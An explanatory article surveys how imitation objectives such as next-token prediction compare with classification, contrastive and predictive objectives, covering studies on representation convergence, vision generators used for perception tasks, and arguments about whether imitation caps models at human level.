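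A more human-like model is not necessarily more useful. Sharing people's errors is the aim for a model of human vision, but it is a defect in a program that reads X-rays. Blurring made CLIP more human-like and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is the human figure. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on their benchmark, 0.674, requires an accuracy of about 67%. This maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because a classifier that makes no errors has none to share with people.

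### One small GPT trained on prediction and on judgement

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, ran a similar comparison with text. They used Brocanto2, an artificial language with 13 words, in which sentences describe moves in a board game. They trained three versions of a two-layer GPT with about 15 million weights:

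- GPT-P learned to predict the next token.
- GPT-F learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical.
- GPT-PF learned both.

All three models learned their tasks. GPT-F judged every test sentence correctly, and 91% of GPT-P's outputs were new, grammatical sentences. GPT-PF reached 97% on judgement and 96% on generation.

Yang and colleagues compared two networks by measuring the distances between each network's representations of every pair of sentences, then correlating the two sets of distances. Between GPT-P and GPT-F, the correlation was only 0.08 in each of the two layers. Copies of the same model with different starting weights correlated at 0.7 or more, so random starting weights do not explain the difference. In the second layer, GPT-PF resembled GPT-F (0.54) more than GPT-P (0.27). Adding next-token prediction to a classification task therefore did not simply give the network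 the representations of a next-token predictor. Similarly, in the experiment on website comments, learning to predict the text did not make a label-last classifier more robust.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in training data as well as objective. GPT-P trained only on grammatical sentences, while GPT-F also needed ungrammatical ones. Some of the gap between their representations may come from this difference in data.

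The researchers also taught Brocanto2 to 102 adults over seven days. The learners did GPT-F's task: they judged sentences and were told after each answer whether they were right. Yet for most of the models' training, the learners' answers resembled GPT-P's representations more closely than GPT-F's, and this reversed only at the end. In brain scans from the first day, GPT-P uniquely explained more of the variation than any other model did. A version trained by reinforcement learning judged about 96% of sentences correctly, but its representations did not significantly match the scans.

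GPT-F was more useful for telling learners apart. The learners' early answers predicted their scores on new sentences on the seventh day with a correlation of 0.27. Adding the brain activity that matched GPT-F raised this to 0.43, while adding the activity that matched GPT-P did not raise it significantly. The difference between the two was only just significant (p = 0.047). Which objective is "closer to people" therefore depends on whether we are asking what learners have in common or how they differ.

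### Two ways to imitate text

Imitation objectives also differ from one another. A next-token predictor uses only the preceding text, while a masked model fills gaps using the text on both sides. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives for training encoders, which are networks that turn a text into a representation for uses such as classification and search. The researchers trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights, using the same 100 billion tokens in the same order for all the main ones. They then trained each model further on 12 labelled datasets, with several learning rates and random seeds, for more than 15,000 runs in total. The table shows the largest models' average scores out of 100, with 40% of the tokens masked in the masked version.

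| Task | Masked | Next-token |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Finding names in a text | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Search | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Much of the question-answering gap comes from one difficult dataset, on which the masked model scored 56 and the next-token model scored 5. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the masked model scored 80 and the next-token model scored 71.

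Next-token training was faster at first. After 2,000 of the 42,000 steps, the medium-sized next-token model scored 48 on search and the masked one scored 31. This is probably because next-token training computes a loss at every token, while masked training computes one at only 40% of them. The next-token models were also less sensitive to the learning rate when later trained on labelled data.

Training on both objectives in turn gave the best results. With the total number of steps fixed, spending the first quarter on next-token training and the rest on masked training reliably beat masked training alone. In another experiment, a fully trained next-token model and a fully trained masked model each received 22,000 more steps of masked training. The model that started with next-token training was then clearly better than the other at classifying sentences and about as good at search and answering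 questions.

This suggests that the next-token model's low scores came largely from its reading direction. It first used the words to the right of a token during the short training on labelled data, when all the models could read both ways. After more training in reading both ways, its next-token training proved at least as useful as a longer course of masked training. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the objective and the reading direction, because the two changed together.

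### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Different objectives may not lead to such different representations in all networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that large models' representations become more alike, whatever their objective, data or type of input. Images and texts are both products of the same world, so models of either should approach a shared statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

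Their main measure counts the neighbours that a vision model and a language model share, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they find the 10 other images that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the 10 other captions that the language model represents most similarly. If 3 of the 10 neighbours come from the same image-caption pairs, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

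Language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, although neither kind had learned from the other's data. CLIP, which learned from captions as well as images, shared even more with the language models. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and datasets, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

Huh and colleagues explain this convergence mainly by the breadth of training. Fewer representations suit a thousand tasks than suit ten, so each added task leaves less room for models to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to contain the representation that suits every task.

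### Tests of the convergence hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of examples. For unrelated models, it grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of values in each representation and n is the number of examples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 chances, and those with 24 and 48 layers give 1,152.

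To correct for both effects, they shuffled the examples so that each image had the wrong caption, and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction changes a raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

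Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of that conclusion. They attribute the loss of the trend to selecting the best layers, which makes the chance level vary from model to model. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction. Whether distances converge therefore remains an open question.

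Counting shared neighbours has a weakness too. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap collapses when the test set is much larger. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 examples but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so overlap in the larger set requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed almost stable.

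Shi and colleagues also studied a simplified model of contrastive learning, the kind of matching task that CLIP learns. They proved that, with enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of the distances between examples, but not on the distances themselves. One might place three examples at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and the other at 1, 4 and 9, so the fourth example has the same nearest neighbours in both. This would explain why neighbours agree better than distances, but several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

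Similarity can also have causes other than learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Their shared transformer design made the models alike before training, which then moved them apart. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that three grouped related concepts together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms in different wording. This fits a simpler explanation, that models agree because they learned which words tend to occur together in similar text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation stands for, since two models may share a spurious correlation as easily as a fact about the world.

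Even if the result about neighbours holds, it implies little about narrow classifiers. The vision models in these tests had learned from large and varied collections of images, and the classifiers among them had to distinguish thousands of classes. GPT-P and GPT-F, whose representations hardly resembled each other, learned a 13-word language, and GPT-F only had to answer yes or no. In Huh and colleagues' data, CLIP models shared fewer neighbours with language models after further training on ImageNet classification, which hints that narrower training reduces convergence.

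## One generative model for many tasks

A classifier trained to sort comments into toxic and acceptable ones can do nothing else. A language model trained only to predict text can sort comments, and it can also translate or summarise them, because people do all of these things in the text it learned from. For example, a bilingual leaflet puts an English sentence next to its French version, and many long forum posts end with a short summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). A model that predicts the words after "TL;DR" well has learned to summarise, at least roughly.

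The user's prompt then selects one of these tasks. OpenAI showed this in 2019 with GPT-2, a next-token predictor with 1.5 billion weights. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, the model continued with a summary, though often a poor one. GPT-3, which followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, could do many more tasks from an instruction and a few examples. On many of them it still performed much worse than models trained for that task alone, as Wiedemer, Li and colleagues point out in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Its successors have since replaced most of those specialised models.

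### In-context learning

Doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. One common account treats it as working out which task is under way. Suppose the prompt is "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Australia →". The list could give capitals or largest cities, since Paris and Tokyo are both. An ideal predictor would weigh the two possibilities:

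$$p(\text{next}|\text{prompt})=\sum_{T}p(T|\text{prompt})\,p(\text{next}|T,\text{prompt})$$

Here T stands for each task that might have produced the prompt. If nine in ten such lists in the training text give capitals and the tenth gives largest cities, the predictor assigns a probability of 90% to Canberra and 10% to Sydney.

The prediction changes if the list also includes "Brazil → São Paulo" before Australia. A list of largest cities would almost always contain this pair, while a list of capitals would contain it only by mistake, say one time in 1,000. The odds in favour of capitals therefore fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, and the probability of Sydney rises to about 99%.

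The model learned in training that Sydney is Australia's largest city, and the Brazilian example in the prompt only showed which fact to use. GPT-3's arithmetic results fit this account. OpenAI found that GPT-3 got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt and over 99% with one. A single solved sum cannot teach addition, so the example must mostly have shown what kind of answer should follow.

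The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real network only approximates it. The formula also assumes that the task, or something like it, occurred in the training text. A prompt can state a rule that nobody has written down before, and the formula does not explain how well a network will follow it.

### Fixed and open lists of answers

The output format matters as much as the training data. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, which its designers chose before training. If none of them stands for okapis, the network cannot name an okapi, however much its hidden layers encode about the animal. To add okapis, the designers need a new output and some labelled photographs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 125 trillion different three-token answers, including labels, numbers and the beginnings of explanations.

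CLIP falls between a narrow classifier and a generative model. Because it learned to match images with captions, a user can give it an image and a new list of captions after training, such as "a photo of an okapi" and "a photo of a zebra", and it will pick the best match without needing any labelled okapis. A model can thus handle an open list of classes without a generative objective, as long as its training target is broad enough. But CLIP only ranks the captions it is given, so it cannot write a sentence about the okapi or draw its outline.

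### Why imitation trailed in vision

Imitation worked well for language models, but in vision it was the weaker method for years. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, list the approaches that led the field, including training on labels and contrastive learning, which CLIP and SimCLR use. Early attempts at generative pre-training improved with scale but did not catch up.

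*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows the gap. The researchers froze several networks and trained simple linear readouts on each, one to label every pixel of a photograph with the kind of thing it showed and another to estimate distances. The usual score for labelling is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap by the total area they cover together, then averages over the classes. If a predicted car and the real one each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score for that car is 80/120, or 67%.

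| | Training objective | Labelling pixels (mIoU) | Error in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | Generative | 23.4 | 0.75 |
| FLUID | Generative | 22.1 | 0.76 |
| CLIP | Contrastive | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| DREAM | Both | 36.8 | 0.60 |

The generative networks were clearly worse on both tasks, but DREAM did better than CLIP, so learning to generate images did not interfere with the contrastive objective.

A linear readout may also put generative models at a disadvantage. These networks divide an image into patches and compute a representation for each. In *CoRe* (2026), contrastive training made every patch encode the identity of the whole image, so a linear readout could recover it from any patch. Generative training made each patch encode its own local appearance and geometry. A small non-linear readout could still recover much of what the linear one missed, so some of the weakness of generative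 features came from how the network arranged information rather than from losing it.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, has long argued that predicting pixels is the wrong objective. In a video of a tree in the wind, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, but a model that has to restore every pixel must still use part of its capacity on the leaves.

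Suppose 10,000 pixels show leaves and 100 show a ball. The error on each leaf pixel is 1, whatever the model does, and the error on each ball pixel is 1 until the model learns to follow the ball. Following the ball perfectly lowers the total error from 10,100 to 10,000, or by about 1%, so the part that requires understanding makes up very little of the loss.

Squared error also leads to blurry predictions. If the ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a faint ball in both places, which never happens. Diffusion models avoid this blur because they generate one possible outcome at a time, but they still have to produce details such as the leaves.

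LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) explains how it works. One encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a representation, and another does the same for a hidden part, y. A predictor P then estimates the second representation from the first, and training reduces the distance D between the estimate and the real one:

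$$\text{loss}=D\big(P(E(x),z),\,\hat E(y)\big)$$

Here E and Ê are the encoders, and z gives the predictor extra information, such as which region is hidden. The loss doesn't include pixels, so the encoders can omit the leaves. This objective isn't imitation, because the model never has to reproduce the video, and it doesn't use labels either.

Because the encoders are free to leave things out, both can give the same output for every video, which makes the prediction always perfect and the representation useless. A pixel predictor avoids this problem because its targets are fixed. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) lists the usual safeguards for joint-embedding methods: blocking the error signal from reaching one of the encoders, making one encoder a slowly changing copy of the other, or rewarding representations that spread out.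 It also repeats the criticisms that such methods do not distinguish meaningful information from noise, and that they favour the image as a whole, which makes them less useful for labelling individual pixels. The video versions have nevertheless done well at recognising actions, with less data than other methods.

### Veo 3

By 2025, generators had become good enough to test by prompting, as GPT-3 was. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and had it generate an eight-second video. To find the objects in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which each object takes on a flat colour while the background fades to green. They did not train the model for any of the tasks. They analysed 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven on which they measured performance.

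Veo 3 outlined objects in 50 easy photographs with an mIoU of 0.74. It scored 0.77 at tracing edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised model. It solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, while Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, solved 14%. It could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but did worse than chance when the object had to be rotated or reflected.

These figures are for the best of ten attempts and, for outlines, the best frame of each video. If attempts were independent, a model that solved a given maze on 14% of them would succeed at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time. A user who did not already know the answer would have to identify the good attempt. The system also included a language model that rewrote the prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that it, not the video model, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a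 language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

Changing the background in the prompt from green to white lowered the score for outlines from 0.74 to 0.66. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because green screens are common in video. If so, the model was partly relying on a task that already occurs in its training data, just as a language model relies on "TL;DR" to summarize text.

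In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) studied Veo 3's internal activations instead of its videos. They mixed noise into a real video, ran the network once, and trained small readouts on each layer's activations. For recognising actions, the best activations came from about three quarters of the way through the network, with 30% to 60% noise. With a readout on these activations, the frozen generator matched or beat encoders trained by contrastive learning, restoring masked pixels or predicting representations. Studies of older video generators had concluded that they captured geometry but little meaning. Those generators were also diffusion models, so the improvement must come from something other than the objective, such as model size or training data.

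Accuracy fell sharply in the last layers. King and colleagues think the network drops abstract information there to restore pixels. LeCun was therefore right that drawing pixels uses up part of a network's capacity, but a network as large as Veo 3 seems to have enough left over.

### Vision Banana

Prompting alone gives pictures that are hard to score, because a generator may choose the wrong colours or add decoration. Gabeur and colleagues therefore trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a little further, so that it would draw its answers in an exact format. They called the result Vision Banana. They added a small share of vision tasks to the generator's original training data and kept its design and its kind of objective. Every answer is an ordinary image that a simple program can decode:

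- To label pixels, the prompt assigns a colour to each class, such as red for "cat". The program gives each pixel the class with the nearest colour.
- To show which way a surface faces, the model uses the red, green and blue values of each pixel as the three coordinates of a direction.
- To estimate distance, it colours each pixel according to a scale that runs from black to white along the edges of the cube of possible colours.

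A distance of d metres is at the fraction

$$f(d)=1-\left(1+\frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

of the way along that scale. The stretch from 1 to 2 metres takes up 13% of the scale, and the stretch from 30 to 31 metres only 0.3%, since small differences matter more close up. The formula can be inverted, so the program can turn a colour back into metres.

The table compares Vision Banana with specialised models on four benchmarks for finding objects. SAM 3 is Meta's segmentation model. As with CLIP, "zero-shot" here means a model did not train on the benchmark's own data. Unlike Veo 3, Vision Banana did train on the same kinds of task.

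| Benchmark and task | Vision Banana | Best other zero-shot model | Best model trained on the benchmark's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: label street scenes | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
| RefCOCOg: outline what a phrase describes | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 |
| ReasonSeg: outline what a question implies | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 65.0 |
| SA-Co/Gold: outline each object of a kind | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 |

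On three of the four benchmarks, a specialist model trained on the benchmark's own data was still well ahead. On ReasonSeg, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro first turned each question into a plain description for Vision Banana. SAM 3 had the same help, so the comparison between the two is fair.

Most of Vision Banana's large lead over the specialist DINO-X on SA-Co/Gold came from a separate language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In most of the test cases, the picture does not contain the object to be outlined. Vision Banana had not learned to leave a picture blank, so Gemini decided whether the object was there. The benchmark's score is roughly the quality of the outlines multiplied by a measure of how well the system detects whether the object is present. Vision Banana scored 56.0 on outlines and 0.84 on presence, while DINO-X scored 55.2 and 0.38.

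For depth, the score is the share of pixels where the estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. For a wall 4 metres away, any estimate between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. Vision Banana averaged 0.929 on four datasets, and the specialist Depth Anything 3 averaged 0.918. Each was better on two of the four, and Vision Banana's overall lead came from one set of indoor scenes, where it scored 0.917 against 0.838. Vision Banana worked without the camera details that Depth Anything 3 uses, and it learned depth only from computer-rendered scenes. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes not included in the average, it scored only 0.643, while the best specialist not trained on nuScenes scored 0.840.

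Vision Banana could still generate images. People preferred its images to those of the original generator 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time. It costs much more to run than a small specialist model.

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the abilities and only needed to learn the format. This is harder to judge because other models at Google supplied the answers for ordinary photographs in the tuning data, so Vision Banana may have learned some of its skill from them. But *Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests in which Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on the original ReasonSeg questions without any tuning, so most of the ability on that task was there from the start.

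### What the tuning adds

Google has published neither the generator nor the data, so Jadon and colleagues repeated the work with FLUX.2 Klein, an open image generator, and public datasets. Their larger model, which has 9 billion weights, averaged 65.6 on Cityscapes with one picture per photograph, without having trained on that dataset. When they ran it 20 times with different colours and took a majority vote for each pixel, it scored 73.9, above Vision Banana's 69.9.

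Voting helped because the model often outlined an object correctly and then painted it in the colour of another class. Jadon and colleagues measured this by assigning the correct class to each region the model had drawn, which raised the score for a single picture from 65.4 to 85.9. After 12,500 of the 100,000 tuning steps, the corrected score was already 83.6, while the ordinary score was 51.1. The model could draw the regions long before it reliably used the requested colours, which supports the idea that tuning mostly teaches the format.

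A smaller experiment shows how the same generator can become either a narrow classifier or a model that follows its prompt. Jadon and colleagues trained one version with a fixed colour for each class, such as blue for cars. They trained another with colours that changed for every photograph and were listed in the prompt.

| Colours in training | Score with the fixed colours | Score with new colours |
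|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 53.9 | 7.1 |
| New for each photograph | 31.5 | 51.0 |

Both versions started from the same generator and learned to produce images, so the objective cannot explain the difference. The model learned to ignore the prompt when the colours were fixed, because it didn't need the information there, but when the colours changed, it could lower the loss only by using the prompt. In-context learning seems to depend on this kind of variety, since training on a task that never changes doesn't require a model to work out the task from the prompt.

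The starting model matters too. Before tuning, the smaller FLUX.2 generator scored 18.5 on the ReasonSeg questions, compared with 70.2 for Nano Banana Pro. Other open generators do well at geometry without tuning but badly at naming things. In *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026), one editor estimated the direction of surfaces about as accurately as Vision Banana, with an average error of 17.7 degrees, but the best score on Cityscapes was 25.7. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) found that only the strongest generators gave accurate results on physical and symbolic puzzles.

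A separate project, also called Open Vision Banana (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), had less success. It used another open generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, and trained only a small set of added weights. Its best score on Cityscapes was 38.6. On one set of indoor photographs, the model got the distance right for at most about half the pixels, but for 93% after each picture was rescaled to the correct overall size. It had learned the shape of a room but not its size, and its size estimate changed with the random noise it started from. The checkpoints whose loss had fallen furthest also tended to be the worst at labelling street scenes, so a model can get better at imitating the training pictures as a whole while getting worse at one of the tasks they contain.

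These results show that generative training can produce first-rate visual features. They do not show that it is better than equally broad discriminative training, because none of the studies included a contrastive model of the same size trained on the same images. Image generators also learn from captions, as CLIP did, and Qwen-Image-2.1 processes its prompts with a separate vision-language model that has 8 billion weights, so some of the generators' knowledge of objects may come from text.

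### Taking hacking out of the training data

If ability comes from the breadth of the training data, removing one subject from that data should damage a broad model less than a narrow one. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tested this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model with about 3 trillion weights. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

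Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's finding that its model became better at breaking into software as post-training grew. The ability came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want to spread the most advanced hacking skills, so it removed the security material and tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material and tasks included. Each test gave the model a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts.

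Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for Kimi K3. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3. By contrast, an image classifier trained without images of okapis cannot name one.

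The most likely reason is that breaking into a program takes mostly general skills that ordinary programming tasks teach, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how it uses memory, and trying again when something fails. However, Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its initial training on text. The filter may also have missed some material.

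The result also reflects broad training as a whole, not just imitation. Much of K3.1 Pro's extra training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a problem rather than for predicting what a person wrote. To measure how much of the ability imitation alone can produce, Moonshot would have to remove the security material before pre-training and test the base model.

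## Whether imitation is capped at human level, and how errors accumulate

Researchers have formalized two arguments that a base model's abilities are limited, and each depends on conditions that its simple version leaves out. The first argument is that a model that learns only to predict what people wrote can't do anything better than people do. The second is that it can't do long tasks, because once it starts writing, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, and one mistake can lead to others.

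### Predicting a text and writing it

Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". Its author could pick two primes and multiply them, which is easy. For a next-token predictor, the product comes first, so it has to factorise the number to predict the factors reliably, which is much harder. Guessing evenly among the 21 two-digit primes gives a loss of about 4.4 bits on the first factor, while factorising the number brings the loss close to zero.

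Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A scientific paper's results section reports what an experiment found, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. A person may spend an hour on a verse that a model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. To predict which mistake someone will make, a model needs information about that person's errors that the person lacks.

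The objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but training may not achieve it. Yudkowsky, for example, did not expect GPT models to factorise large numbers. Likewise, under the theorem by Mazor and colleagues, an efficient predictor cannot benefit from structure that it could find only by reversing a one-way function.

In a long comment on Yudkowsky's post, one critic agreed that imitation isn't capped at human level but rejected much of the argument. The critic argued that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, a task that has no upper limit either. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, yet they never learn to, so the behavior a loss function rewards is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn. The critic added that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that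 causes it, which makes the predictor an imitator after all.

Yudkowsky answered that the post claimed only that being human is not enough to do GPT's task. The critic replied that comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires a standard of performance. Neither task is simply harder, since a person couldn't predict web text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 couldn't function as a person. The critic guessed that GPT-4 had learned some methods because they help to predict people, and others because people's writing displays them. Methods copied from people would presumably stop improving near the human level sooner than methods the network found itself.

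### Simulators and levels of description

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, proposed a different description. A trained model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the objects that obey those laws. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person making plans, and they have no stake in what either does. Likewise, a good predictor can continue the speech of an expert or of a fool. Its ability limits how clever a character can be, but a cleverer model does not necessarily produce cleverer characters.

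Imitation may still cap a model's answers in practice, because a base model continues a question with likely text, and a likely answer may be wrong even if the model could have produced the right one. janus quotes a user who asked GPT-3 to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and then got the correct answer. An ordinary test question may therefore measure the ability of the character that the prompt leads the model to simulate, and underestimate the model's own.

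In janus's view, a model's ability is not limited to that of the most capable person in its data either. The post's example is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from records of play and their scores. A user names a high score, and the network predicts the moves that would go with it. According to janus, it can match the best methods of learning from recorded play even when the recorded moves are random.

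One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a predictor with a loop that samples tokens and adds them to the prompt is a simulator in this sense. Another described a case where the two differ. Suppose the training data give each text after its hash, a short code that a one-way function computes from the text. Someone producing such a pair would choose the text first and then compute its hash. A trained predictor writes a random hash and then an unrelated text. If each character of the hash has 16 possible values, assigning them equal probabilities gives a loss of 4 bits per character. A confident guess based on one imagined text would nearly always be wrong, and the loss would be far higher. Training thus discourages the model from settling on a hidden plan before it writes.

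Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, objects to drawing conclusions about a model's thinking from its training objective, because next-token prediction shapes a network without describing what the network computes. Alexander compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander adds that the brain also learns by predicting its sensory input, yet people can still do mathematics.

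Alexander's example is research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The network represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's length by rotating that curve. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective. The argument removes one reason to expect a cap at human level, but it doesn't establish how far any particular network will get.

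### Chess players and majority votes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the cap directly by training networks with 50 million weights to predict the text of online chess games, one character at a time. The networks had no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The researchers then rated each network over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

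The first two networks reached ratings of around 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,450 can expect to score about 93% of the points against a player rated 1,000, so the first network was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. It played this well only at a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable move more strongly.

The explanation is a kind of vote. Suppose three players choose independently between two moves, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

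$$0.6^3 + 3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

The majority is thus right 64.8% of the time, although no player exceeds 60%. With more players, the figure approaches 100%.

A network that perfectly imitates many such players gives the right move a probability of 60%. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Probability of the right move | Probability of the wrong move |
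|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

At a temperature of 1, the network plays like a randomly chosen player. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect imitator at this temperature cannot beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature removes this cap on imitation.

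The vote can also combine different skills. Suppose one player always finds the right move in openings and another always finds it in endings. In the other phase, each picks at random among ten moves, so each is right 55% of the time overall. In every position, the perfect imitator gives the right move a probability of 55% and each wrong move 5%, so at a low temperature it would play both phases perfectly.

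The proof is consistent with Yudkowsky's example because it compares the model with people who answer the same question from the same information. Whoever wrote the list of primes knew the factors first, so a perfect imitator that reads only the product would give factors that the writer could not have worked out from it.

Voting doesn't help when the players make the same mistakes, because three players who share a bad habit are right no more often than one of them. It makes results worse when each player is usually wrong. For example, if three players each independently pick the better of two moves 40% of the time, the majority picks it 35.2% of the time. A brilliant move that only one player in twenty finds also usually loses the vote.

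The third network may not have exceeded a rating of 1,500 because the players it learned from made the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a stronger player who makes random errors, while players rated 1,500 differ less from one another. In common positions, the moves in the third dataset were indeed less varied. But the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and they compared only three datasets.

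The improvement came mostly from avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network then chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result is about removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

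### Writing as behaviour cloning

The second argument, about length, comes from robotics, where researchers often train machines by behaviour cloning, which means copying what demonstrators do in each situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds that token to the text. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text.

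The difficulty is a distribution shift that the model itself causes. During training, it always predicts from real text, a practice called teacher forcing, but when it writes, it predicts from its own output. A self-driving car that has learned only from good drivers may drift towards the edge of the road, where it has no examples of what to do. The taxi networks trained only on efficient routes in Manhattan had a similar problem, because their training data rarely showed what to do after a wrong turn.

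A simple calculation makes long outputs look hopeless. If each token is right with a probability of 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 tokens are all right is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

For 10,000 tokens, it is about 0.005%. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) lists LeCun among the critics who have made this argument.

The calculation assumes there is one right answer and no error can be repaired. But most sentences have many acceptable continuations, and a writer can notice a mistake and fix it. If a checker catches 99% of the errors and the model tries again each time, only about one token in 100,000 is wrong, and the chance that a 1,000-token text has no errors rises to 99%.

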